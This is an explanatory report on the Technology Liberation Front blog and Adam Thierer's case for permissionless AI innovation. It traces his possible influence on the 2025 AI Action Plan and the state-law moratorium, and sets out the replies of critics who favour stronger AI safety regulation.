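# The Technology Liberation Front and AI policy: its influence, its critics and its predictions

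## What the Technology Liberation Front is and what it argued about AI

The Technology Liberation Front (TLF) is a libertarian group blog about American technology policy. Adam Thierer, a think-tank analyst in Washington, started it with a few colleagues on 14 August 2004, and for most of its history its contributors wrote about broadband, copyright, privacy and free speech online. They began writing about artificial intelligence later, and Thierer wrote nearly all of the AI posts. In those posts, and at much greater length elsewhere, he argues that people should be free to build and release AI systems without first asking a regulator for permission. The blog had only about 16,000 visitors a month in 2009. It is worth studying mainly because the Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress took a similar position on AI in 2025.

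### The blog and its authors

Thierer modeled the blog on the Volokh Conspiracy, a group blog of law professors. In a fifth-anniversary post for the Technology Liberation Front (2009), Thierer recalled asking other policy analysts whether a similar blog about internet issues was worth the trouble. Tim Lee, then a recent college graduate and a writer at the libertarian Cato Institute, recalled in his farewell post there discussing with Thierer whether anyone wanted one.

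In the Technology Liberation Front's opening post, *Welcome to the TLF* (2004), Thierer complained that politicians had once talked of keeping their "Hands off the Net", but the government now had its hands all over it. The blog's motto describes it as "dedicated to keeping politicians' hands off the 'net and everything else related to technology". According to Ashbrook's *Liberty Loving Technophiles Blog* (2004), a notice from the same month, the first contributors came from the Pacific Research Institute, Cato, the Heritage Foundation and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, all free-market or conservative think tanks.

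More than 50 people had written for the blog by its fifteenth birthday, and many of them stayed in the same small policy circle. Berin Szóka, who wrote prolifically for the blog from 2008, founded the think tank TechFreedom, according to Cato Unbound's *Berin Szóka*. Brent Skorup, who wrote mostly on telecoms and drones, moved from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University to Cato, according to the Federalist Society. Jennifer Huddleston joined the blog in 2017 and was at Cato by 2023. The Technology Liberation Front's *15 Years of the Tech Liberation Front* (2019) and the older round-ups published with it show that Roslyn Layton, who wrote one of the most-read posts, served on Donald Trump's transition team. Lee went into journalism instead, and now writes a newsletter that Reason's *Understanding AI Helps Separate the Sci From the Fi* praises for covering AI like any other news subject.

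Thierer began his career at the Adam Smith Institute in London in 1991, then worked at Heritage, Cato and the Progress & Freedom Foundation, where he was president. After twelve years at Mercatus, he joined the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, where he is still a senior fellow.

The blog was busiest early on. Its authors published about 890 posts a year in the first five years and about 675 a year in the next two, and the Technology Liberation Front's *TLF Turns 7* (2011) acknowledged the slowdown. In the Technology Liberation Front's *TLF at 15* (2019), Thierer explained that many contributors had left for other publications or for jobs that ruled out blogging, and that others had moved their daily thoughts to Twitter.

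Most of the Technology Liberation Front's authors had left by the time the AI debate reached the blog. Between September 2022 and December 2024, it published 22 posts in the category covered by its *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics* feed. One, by Skorup, is about drones. Nearly all the rest announce something that Thierer had published or said elsewhere, such as an R Street study, a column in the newspaper The Hill, an essay on the publishing site Medium or a podcast. Only three of the posts appeared in 2024, and they were two event videos and a pointer to a column. The running list of AI work that Thierer kept on the site has more than 150 entries going back to 2013, and six of them give the blog as the place of publication. That count understates the blog's share a little because it leaves out pieces that Thierer posted in two places at once, but the proportions are about right.

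The blog now looks dormant. When its feed was last available, in April 2026, Thierer's latest post on any subject was dated 19 December 2024. The running list ends on 3 April 2025 with a note sending readers to Medium. A search feed from August 2026 shows no later change, though it covers only posts matching one search term. Thierer still writes about AI policy for the R Street Institute. He is the first author of its *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which attacks a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, and he contributed to its *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) in November. Anyone who credits "the blog" with an effect on policy in 2025 or 2026 is therefore almost certainly referring to Thierer's work at R Street.

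### The argument, step by step

Thierer calls his position *permissionless innovation*, meaning that people may build and release new technology without prior approval, and society deals with harms as they appear. The opposite is the *precautionary principle*, which keeps a technology off the market until its makers show that it is acceptably safe. In a 2022 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer granted that many hybrids lie between the two, but argued that what matters most is whether the law starts closer to a red light or a green one. In a Technology Liberation Front post of 2 April 2023, he wrote that the right default for AI, as for the internet, is "innovation allowed".

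In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, an R Street Institute study, Thierer (2023) treats AI development as innocent until proven guilty, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict it. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he said that the case for precaution becomes stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". If a harm must meet all five conditions, precaution would be hard to justify even against the worst harms that people fear from advanced AI. Those harms would be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody can yet demonstrate that they are probable, and by the time they were immediate it might be too late to act.

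Thierer gives two reasons for setting the bar there. The first is that policymakers, in his view, neglect what is lost when a useful product is never built. People harmed by a faulty product can complain and sue, but nobody can count those who would have benefited from a missing one. His usual example is nuclear power, which he thinks precautionary rules nearly eliminated. The second reason is that people mostly learn what a technology does by using it, so waiting for all the answers first amounts to an indefinite ban. He argued this in an October 2022 post about the familiar call to "have a conversation" about AI before going further, and asked who would decide when the conversation was over.

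The next step concerns what should happen when harms do turn up. Thierer wants governments to try the law they already have before they write more. His June 2023 post "Is AI Really an Unregulated Wild West?" is the fullest statement of this on the blog, though it too condenses an R Street piece. The federal government, he pointed out, has 2.1 million employees and 50 independent commissions, and many of them were already at work on AI:

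- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had that February required a recall of Tesla's "full self-driving" software, with an update to more than 300,000 cars.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had explained how anti-discrimination law covers hiring algorithms.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had done the same for lending.

People can also sue over injuries under the common law without waiting for an AI statute. Thierer would discuss a new rule only if all this left a gap.

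Thierer puts *soft law* alongside binding law, meaning standards, codes and guidance that steer behaviour without legal force. The example he cites most readily is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer, 2023) adds professional codes of ethics, audits of algorithms and impact assessments. He likes audits as a professional practice but distrusts legal requirements for them, because he expects compulsory audits to become slow, politicised paperwork.

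Where new rules are needed, Thierer wants them to target particular uses of AI, such as driving, lending or diagnosis. He opposes rules that apply to systems simply because they are powerful. He therefore opposes licences for developing large models, as well as limits on computing power, which he calls a "war on computation". He told R Street's interviewer that a more powerful system is not necessarily more dangerous. Most advocates of AI safety law disagree with his approach, and their proposals usually regulate models based on their capability, whatever their eventual use.

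An AI company that sells across the United States has to obey every state's law at once, and Thierer argued in January 2024 that the resulting *state patchwork* would kill AI innovation by "a thousand cuts". His remedy is *preemption*, federal law that overrides state and local law on the same matter. He was pessimistic about getting it because, as far as he could tell, no AI bill then before Congress would have preempted much, and he feared that Congress would add federal mandates to the state ones.

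The view that AI policy should be left to Washington is Thierer's own conclusion, not a standing principle of the TLF. Five months earlier, in the same AI category of the blog, Skorup had welcomed federal guidance recognising that states and cities have some authority over drones flying low over private land, and had called it a gain for property rights and federalism. The two positions can be reconciled, since low-flying drones are a more local matter than software.

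Finally, Thierer points to a precedent from the 1990s, when the Clinton administration and Congress chose a light national framework for the internet over the licensing and monopoly protection of the telephone and broadcasting era. American companies went on to lead the world, and he wants the same choice for AI. He therefore saw the Biden administration's "AI Bill of Rights", a set of principles for automated systems, as a break with a bipartisan success.

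The argument relies heavily on this precedent, which is hard to square with the blog's beginnings. Thierer launched the TLF in 2004 because he thought the hands-off promise had already been broken and regulators were intervening throughout the internet. By 2023 the same period was being cited as the model of restraint that made American technology great. These accounts could both be true if the rules of the 2000s fell mainly on telephone, cable and broadcasting companies while websites stayed free of them. But then the lesson of the 1990s is narrower than "regulate lightly and the industry will flourish", since the industry flourished with a fair amount of regulation around it.

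### A medical tool under each default

Suppose a company builds software that reads chest scans and flags possible tumours. Under the precautionary principle, no hospital may use it until the company has shown a regulator, perhaps through clinical trials, that it misses few cancers and raises few false alarms. The wait protects patients if the software is bad, but if it is good, some patients will go without it while they have tumours it would have caught.

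Under permissionless innovation, the hospital can start using the software right away. Doctors compare its findings with their own, and professional bodies publish advice on when to trust it. If it proves unreliable, a regulator recalls it or an injured patient sues. Patients benefit sooner, but the first ones bear more of the risk.

American medicine does not offer that second path for many such products, which complicates Thierer's case. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices and approves them before sale, so their makers need permission to sell them. Thierer's June 2023 post lists this power, along with the agency's power of recall, as evidence that government already regulates AI. In medicine, then, "rely on existing law" conflicts with "innovation allowed", and it is unclear from the post alone which one Thierer would give up. He asks at the end whether some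 agencies already overregulate, but he names the Federal Aviation Administration, not the FDA.

### What Thierer accepts about risk

Thierer accepts that AI can cause harm. In *My Latest Study on AI Governance*, posted on the Technology Liberation Front on 20 April 2023, he wrote that "some safeguards will be needed" and called for a culture of safety through "ethics-by-design", or building ethical safeguards into a system from the start. He also endorsed keeping humans in the loop. The study that the post announces sets the goal of reducing risk, because eliminating it would be unrealistic. In a column for The Hill, Thierer also criticised his own side, saying that AI "accelerationists", who want development to go as fast as possible, sometimes dismiss legitimate concerns too casually.

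The concession would require little new law. In the April post, he names no new binding rule that he would support, and the safeguards he describes are ones that developers and professional bodies would adopt themselves or that existing agencies could already enforce. He goes slightly further in his June 2023 post on existential risk, where he accepts that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses of AI. He rejects bans and pauses in the same post, arguing that many countries would not agree to them.

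His tone changes with the size of the claimed danger. When the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause on giant AI models, he wrote of a *technopanic*, his word for public alarm about a technology that he considers out of proportion to the evidence. That September he called the existential risk from very powerful AI hypothetical and the risk from authoritarian control over computing "very real". He does consider catastrophic risks, but he takes most seriously the harm governments might cause while trying to prevent an AI catastrophe.

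### What would count as influence

Many officials now talk the way Thierer does, but that is weak evidence that he influenced them. Phrases such as "permissionless innovation" and "hands off the internet" have circulated for years among the think tanks where the blog's contributors worked, and Thierer traces the underlying policy to the Clinton administration. A White House aide who writes that innovation should come first could have picked up the idea from any of these sources, from an industry lobbyist, or from general policy debate.

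A specific, dated proposal is better evidence of influence. If Thierer proposes an unusual measure, such as the "learning period moratorium" on new AI rules that he set out at R Street in May 2024, and a bill with the same measure follows, the timing is consistent with influence and coincidence is less likely. The drafters and Thierer might still have drawn on a common source, but that becomes less likely the more unusual details the two texts share. Appearances before Congress are weaker evidence than they seem. Thierer (2024) argued for a pro-innovation AI policy before the Joint Economic Committee in June of that year, which shows that legislators heard the argument but not that any of them acted on it.

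The best evidence would be a statement from a staff member or official who helped write the policy, saying which paper they worked from. If they named an R Street filing, that would be evidence of Thierer's and R Street's influence, but not necessarily the blog's. The blog would deserve credit only if the idea appeared there first or reached the drafter through it. Thierer's habits make that unlikely. His January 2024 post calling for preemption, for example, went up the day after the column in The Hill that it advertised.

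## Evidence of influence in White House and congressional documents

Two official texts from 2025 are the most likely places to find Thierer's influence. One is the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's main AI policy document, which the White House released on 23 July after receiving a long list of requests from R Street. The other is a ten-year ban on state AI laws that House Republicans wrote into a budget bill in May, a year after Thierer had proposed something similar. Both cases concern his work at R Street, not the blog, which was largely inactive by 2025.

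### R Street's requests and the AI Action Plan

Trump ordered the plan in January 2025, and the White House then asked the public what should go into it. The R Street Institute replied in March with a comment that Thierer signed, urging the administration to treat AI as Washington had treated the internet in the 1990s. Nine of its more specific requests bear comparison with the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025):

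| R Street's request | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear away agency rules that slow AI, and rely on existing law | A government-wide search for rules to revise or repeal, and a review of Federal Trade Commission cases begun under Biden | Adopted |
| Spare open models from heavy regulation | A "supportive environment" for open models, including easier access to computing power | Adopted and extended |
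| Keep federal AI standards voluntary | Tests of frontier models in partnership with their developers | Mostly adopted |
| Preempt state AI laws, or pause them with a moratorium | Less federal AI money for states with burdensome AI rules | Changed |
| Open up electricity markets and let data centres choose their supplier | Faster permits, priority for power plants that can run on demand, and a halt to early plant closures | Changed |
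| Protect AI systems from government control of speech | Free-speech language, plus a ban on federal purchases of ideologically biased models | Changed |
| Set immigration policy so that AI talent keeps coming | Training for American workers, and nothing on immigration | Absent |
| Treat AI training on copyrighted works as fair use | Nothing | Absent |
| Revise and limit Biden's export controls | Stricter enforcement and new controls | Reversed |

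R Street's influence would be easiest to see where it wanted something the administration was not already inclined to do. The main tests were immigration, where R Street made no progress, and export controls, where it made little. It did best on deregulation and open models, which Trump officials already favoured. R Street noted in its comment that Vice President JD Vance had strongly supported open-source AI.

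On export controls, R Street argued that the United States could not stop Chinese progress by limiting American innovation. It cited R1, a powerful model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released despite American restrictions on chips. The White House instead proposed location checks on advanced chips and controls on more of the components used in chipmaking machines. R Street had accepted that some hardware controls would remain, but it wanted fewer. The plan's programme for selling complete American AI systems to allies was closer to R Street's position.

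R Street asked, "Most importantly", for a national framework that would override state laws. The White House offered a weaker measure, telling agencies that distribute AI funding to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and the Federal Communications Commission to check whether state AI rules obstructed its work. The same passage says Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". The Senate had rejected the moratorium three weeks earlier, and spending conditions were among the few tools the White House had that didn't require Congress.

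R Street's assessment of the plan, published the day it was released, was much more favorable than the table would suggest. In *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, R Street Institute analysts wrote that the plan "aligns closely" with their priorities. They singled out its call for a "try-first" culture, which they thought reflected "the general ethos" of permissionless innovation. But they objected to the requirement that the government buy only language models "free from top-down ideological bias", which they considered unnecessary regulation.

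The plan never uses the phrase "permissionless innovation", either in its introduction or in the recommendations reproduced in AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The "try-first" passage is mainly about customers. In it, the White House complained that hospitals and other large organisations adopt AI slowly, and blamed distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. Thierer would agree about the regulation, but blaming a lack of standards suggests that some rules help adoption. The White House proposed setting up places where companies could test AI quickly with help from regulators, provided they shared the results. R Street's reading fits the plan's general attitude, but the plan's resemblance to Thierer's work is too loose to show that anyone borrowed from him.

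### Other possible sources for the plan

Much of what R Street requested was already Republican policy. In 2020 the first Trump administration's budget office told agencies that they "must avoid a precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossibly high standard. It told them to compare an AI system's risks and benefits with those of whatever the system would replace. The guidance favoured sector-by-sector policies, pilot programmes and voluntary standards, and it encouraged agencies to address burdensome state laws. R Street quoted it approvingly in March 2025 and asked the new administration to build on it. Trump's officials could therefore have drawn most of the deregulatory part of the plan from their own earlier guidance. Thierer had been writing about AI for years by 2020 and might have influenced that guidance too, but R Street does not claim this in its comment.

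R Street's comment was also just one of more than 10,000 that the White House says it received. Some of the same requests came from others with more money and better access, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which R Street's comment quotes on the damage that a patchwork of state laws would do to startups.

The influence of the venture capitalists around David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, is a stronger rival explanation. Sacks is one of the plan's three named authors, and the podcast he hosts with three other investors co-hosted its launch. *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025), an Associated Press report published by CP24, traced many of the plan's ideas to technology lobbyists and to the Silicon Valley investors who had backed Trump's campaign. Sacks had also been attacking "woke AI" since early 2024, when Google's image generator depicted the American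 founders as Black, Asian and Native American men. The investors' influence would therefore explain both the deregulation and the bias rule that R Street disliked, whereas R Street's influence could explain only the deregulation.

Thierer had a personal connection to the drafting. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the plan inside the White House, had co-written an essay with him in April 2025, and R Street's March comment cites Ball twice, on open models and on DeepSeek. The two men evidently knew each other's work, so Thierer's ideas could easily have reached the White House through Ball. But the citations show that Thierer also drew on Ball's work, and people who already agree often write together. In his account of the plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, published in Hyperdimensional, Ball credited federal agencies with sharpening the text and called the thousands of public comments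 "essential", but did not mention Thierer or R Street.

### The moratorium from proposal to defeat

The case for Thierer's influence is stronger for the moratorium, because his proposal was unusual and came well before Congress took it up. He published it at R Street on 29 May 2024 and presented it to the Joint Economic Committee six days later, asking Congress to block new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes during a "learning period" and to override state rules that conflicted with national policy.

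Thierer's main model for the moratorium was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and cities from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on internet access and online commerce. He later added a 2004 law that restrained federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. These precedents show that Congress can pause regulation of a young industry and that the pause can last a long time. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight provision runs until 2028. Congress did not promptly write the postponed rules in either case, though Thierer presents the moratorium as time to learn before legislating.

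On 3 April 2025 Thierer sent the idea of a learning period moratorium to a House working group under Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) said that he would prefer full preemption but doubted that Congress could agree on its scope, so he proposed a moratorium instead. At a minimum, he wanted it to stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models. He also wanted Congress to consider blocking laws on AI discrimination like Colorado's. Existing laws would still apply to AI. He did not specify how many years the moratorium should last.

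Less than six weeks later, on Sunday 11 May, Guthrie released a budget text containing a ten-year moratorium. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that his committee approved the text that Wednesday after rejecting an amendment to remove the moratorium. The clause, which the privacy association IAPP printed, barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems.

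Guthrie's version differed from Thierer's, which proposed a pause on new federal and state rules. The House clause left the federal government free to regulate but would have suspended enforcement of AI laws that states had already passed. The drafters were therefore not copying Thierer's text, but both proposals share the less common idea of a temporary freeze imposed before Congress has a national standard to replace it.

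Thierer testified for the moratorium before a House subcommittee on 21 May. He cited figures, reported by Privacy Daily (2025), that European businesses spend about 40% of their technology budgets on complying with regulation. The moratorium clause was already ten days old, so his testimony cannot have inspired it. In June he and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, published a guide to the proposal, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025). By then Thierer was advocating for a bill that others were steering.

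The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) names Thierer as the person who "first proposed" the AI moratorium, and a writer at Tech Policy Press agreed that he had floated it first. In a news interview excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, Thierer said that he had suggested the idea in 2024 but had written none of the language that was before Congress.

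Thierer's proposal was specific and dated, and a committee chairman whose working group had just received it produced a similar bill, but the evidence includes no statement from a drafter about where the clause came from. In a separate article, IAPP credited Guthrie with first proposing the provision. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the provision was the top priority for large companies including Microsoft and Meta, and both Sacks and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported it. The anti-tax group ATR also used the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent, so by the summer of 2025 Thierer was not alone in making that comparison. Most likely, Thierer supplied the idea, or at least a respectable version of it, and the industry and the White House supplied the political pressure to pass it.

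The House passed the budget bill with the moratorium intact. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. The R Street Institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding* includes Thierer's comment to a reporter that this would probably help the moratorium satisfy the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of such bills. He wanted Congress to follow the moratorium with a federal framework, and perhaps to give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests frontier models.

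Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It collapsed when the right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon and others complained to her office, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Blackburn joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to strike the whole provision, and on 1 July the Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1.

Republicans were less united than that margin suggests. Cruz, Guthrie, Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had fought for the moratorium, mainly as a way to beat China. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson opposed it in the Senate, as did Marjorie Taylor Greene in the House. PBS reported that Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a majority of Republican governors in a letter against it. Most of these opponents distrusted large technology companies or wanted to protect states' rights. The Heritage Foundation,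 Thierer's former employer, also opposed the moratorium. Thierer told the Associated Press that hostility to Big Tech had been "the differentiating factor". His idea had reached the House leadership and the White House, but much of the party was not persuaded.

### Preemption after the defeat

Cruz told reporters that the moratorium would "absolutely" return, according to The Dispatch, and it did within months. Republicans were again circulating language in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They tried to put a ten-year moratorium into the annual defence bill but dropped it, according to 960 The Patriot's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium*. Trump responded that December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.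 An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so Thierer's central request still depended on Congress.

Supporters in Congress began to describe the moratorium differently. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican whose views on interstate commerce Thierer often quotes, said in early 2026 that he had been "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), he said its sponsors had wanted to start a conversation about what Washington should regulate and what it should leave to the states. He was by then working on a national framework with common guardrails, which is closer to conventional preemption than to a pause on new rules.

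By June that effort had produced a bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, describes the obstacles it faced. Technology companies had access to the people writing federal legislation. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, found that a dozen congressional aides had flown to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted preemption. This much direct lobbying makes it hard to credit any later bill to a think-tank paper from 2024.

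The White House meanwhile sought votes elsewhere. It offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital imitations of real people, and federal age checks if Congress would block state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Free-speech groups and R Street opposed the trade. R Street's March 2025 comment had asked for strong protection of online speech alongside preemption, and the White House was now offering to give up some of that protection to get preemption. Thierer's allies in government evidently valued preemption more than the wider libertarian programme the blog had promoted since 2004.

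The administration also kept opposing state rules for the most powerful models. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter. Fiefia later defeated a sitting senator of his own party (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). That July, the campaign group Public First Action put $15 million into winning conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026). The Republican opponents of 2025 thus gained money and at least one election victory.

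The AI Action Plan included federal testing of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, so the White House never ignored frontier safety altogether, but it was slow to adopt binding rules. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies were responsible for making their systems safe. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, Sacks told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop pretending that the companies needed anyone else's permission. Thierer had always expected companies to provide many of the safeguards, and Republican leaders now took the same position on the most powerful models.

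Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Republicans will then be unable to repeat what they did in 2025, when they used a budget bill to pass the moratorium through the House and bring it to the Senate floor without Democratic votes. After the election, the newsletter Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. Such a law could still include preemption, because companies want a single national standard and Democrats could demand safety rules in return. That would give Thierer only part of what he wants, since he has long argued that Congress should override the states without adding federal mandates.

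## The case against permissionless AI policy, and the replies

Most critics of permissionless AI policy never mention Thierer, and the blog hardly features in the debate. The few who answer him are especially useful because they address his actual arguments. Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, debated him at a September 2023 webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, name him when they set out the libertarian view, which they then argue against at length. Helen Toner of Georgetown University joined him on a Lawfare podcast, *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), but that episode was mostly a post-mortem on the moratorium.

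Other critics attack permissionless AI policy in general. In *AI #132 Part 2*, for instance, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was answering the head of the Cato Institute. Such objections apply to Thierer only where he makes the argument being criticized.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Thierer's case for learning by trial and error assumes that society survives its errors and can correct them. Society can recover from a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it might not recover from a model that helps someone design a pandemic virus. Winter and Bullock argue that support for permissionless innovation usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will ever become that capable. They agree with much of what Thierer says about nuclear power, his favourite example, including that excessive regulation probably led to many deaths from air pollution. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy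 nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock think very advanced AI could have comparable military importance.

Some invented figures help to show where the two sides disagree. Suppose that delaying a model for a year deprives society of 100 units of benefit, and that releasing it untested carries a 1% chance of a disaster that does 50,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 500 units, so if a year of testing halves the chance of disaster, it prevents 250 units of expected harm and is worth the delay. If the chance of disaster is only 0.1%, the same testing prevents just 25 units and isn't worth the delay. The break-even point is a 0.4% chance of disaster.

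The quality of the tests matters as much as the odds. If the risk is 1% and testing removes only a tenth of it, testing saves 50, which doesn't justify the delay. Two people with the same values could therefore reach opposite conclusions about regulation because they disagree about the odds or about what testing achieves.

Cost-benefit rules do not fully settle the matter. The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research group, says that regulation should correct a "demonstrated" market failure and that its benefits should exceed its costs. In the 1% case, testing meets the second condition but not the first, and it would also fail Thierer's requirement that a harm be highly probable.

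Some scholars would skip this calculation because they think even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock disagree, pointing out that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that restricting it in democracies may not reduce the danger if authoritarian states keep developing it.

Thierer's main reply is that measures to prevent existential risks could be as dangerous as the risks themselves. He makes this argument in *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, an R Street study that he summarised on the Technology Liberation Front in June 2023. The study starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some future invention could make civilisation easy to destroy unless governments acquire extraordinary powers of surveillance and control. Thierer responds that Bertrand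 Russell predicted in 1951 that human life would probably end within the century unless a single world government held all the major weapons. Russell was wrong, and Thierer thinks a world government would have brought dangers that Russell never seriously considered.

In the example, testing at a 1% risk leaves a net gain of 150. If the authority in charge of testing created even a 0.3% chance of a tyranny as harmful as the disaster, that gain would disappear. Anyone who proposes worldwide control of computing should answer this reply, but it is much weaker against a national testing requirement, which falls far short of world government.

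He also doubts that global controls would work. In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, he warned that stopping unlicensed developers from training powerful systems would require "Orwellian" surveillance. At Brookings, he pointed out that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it. He also noted that the United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon-180B, an open model beyond the reach of American regulators, and that China had 227 of the world's top 500 supercomputers to America's 118.

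Hendrycks replied that the supercomputer ranking presumably counted machines built on ordinary processors, which matter little for AI. American companies dominate in the graphics chips that do matter, and he saw Washington's influence over their supply as a practical means of control. He added that even rival states share an interest in preventing engineered pandemics. Hendrycks made the stronger argument about chips, but Falcon is harder for him to answer, because chip controls do nothing about a model people have already downloaded.

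Thierer's replies rest on a general view about fear of technology. In *On Pausing AI*, Thierer (2023) wrote that the AI technopanic was growing faster than any he had covered in 31 years. A month earlier he had asked on the blog why, after so many automation scares, everyone wasn't already unemployed. The technopanic thesis is in effect an argument from base rates, that people should discount the present alarm because most past ones were false.

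That is a reasonable starting point, but experts have also erred in the other direction. Winter and Bullock mention the epidemiologists who played down COVID-19 in early 2020, and the International Energy Agency, which underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade. The historical record is also biased for the worst risks, because nobody would be left to record a mistake that ended civilisation. And many of the people raising the alarm about AI work on it, so "panic" is a poor description of their concern, even if they are wrong. Hendrycks said he organised a 2023 statement on extinction risk because many academics were worried but afraid to speak up. R Street Institute's own *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026) noted that employees at several leading AI companies were calling for more oversight.

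### Gaps in existing law

Thierer has argued for years that America doesn't need a special regulator for intelligent machines. When the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a federal robotics commission in 2014, Thierer wrote a reply opposing it. In June 2023 he made the same case with more evidence, listing agencies that were already acting on AI. Besides the car, employment and lending regulators, the list included the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was preparing to address AI in investing, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had threatened action over deceptive claims about AI.

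Hadfield agreed with much of this at Brookings and didn't want to rush into licensing. But she argued that little existing law deals with AI systems that act autonomously in markets and politics. She also argued that regulators can't see what companies are building and academics can't reproduce it in their own laboratories. She proposed a national register of the largest models. Nobody could sell or use an unregistered one, and developers would have to disclose each model's size, training data, known capabilities and test results to the regulator.

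Thierer replied that no technology had ever received so much study before its widespread release, and that people would "muddle through" as they had with the internet. That doesn't answer Hadfield's point, because a regulator can't learn what a particular unreleased model can do from hundreds of ethics papers about AI. Thierer did concede that he was "all right with certain types of registration" and that a certain amount of transparency was practical, subject to trade secrets and security. The two were closer on this question than his talk of a "war on computation" would suggest.

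Parts of Thierer's 2023 list have since lost their force. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025, and the SEC withdrew its proposed rule on predictive analytics that June. The AI Action Plan then ordered a review of FTC cases begun under Biden. The recall powers over cars and medical devices remain because they rest on statute. When Frazier and Thierer argued in June 2025 that existing law would protect people during a moratorium, they quoted Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair, and a joint statement by Biden-era enforcement officials. The laws were still in force, but the officials who had promised to apply them to AI had left office. A defender of Thierer could fairly answer that a hostile administration would neglect a new AI agency too.

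Self-regulation has a related weakness, which Hendrycks described as a collective action problem. AI companies would like to be more careful, but each fears that a less scrupulous rival will overtake it. Thierer's answer was that voluntary promises to the White House are not really voluntary, because a "sword of Damocles" hangs over the companies that make them. That explains well why soft law can work, but it is hard to reconcile with his learning period moratorium, because a promise by Congress not to legislate for several years would remove the threat.

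Some people who want more regulation than Thierer does share his objections to licensing. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, called licences impractical and anti-competitive in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), but he still wanted binding standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who spoke before the Brookings panel, gave a practical reason for relying on regulators, which is also a problem for Thierer's preference for targeted laws. One bill on facial recognition had taken Lieu more than two years to produce, and he thought Congress could never write a separate law for every harmful use of AI.

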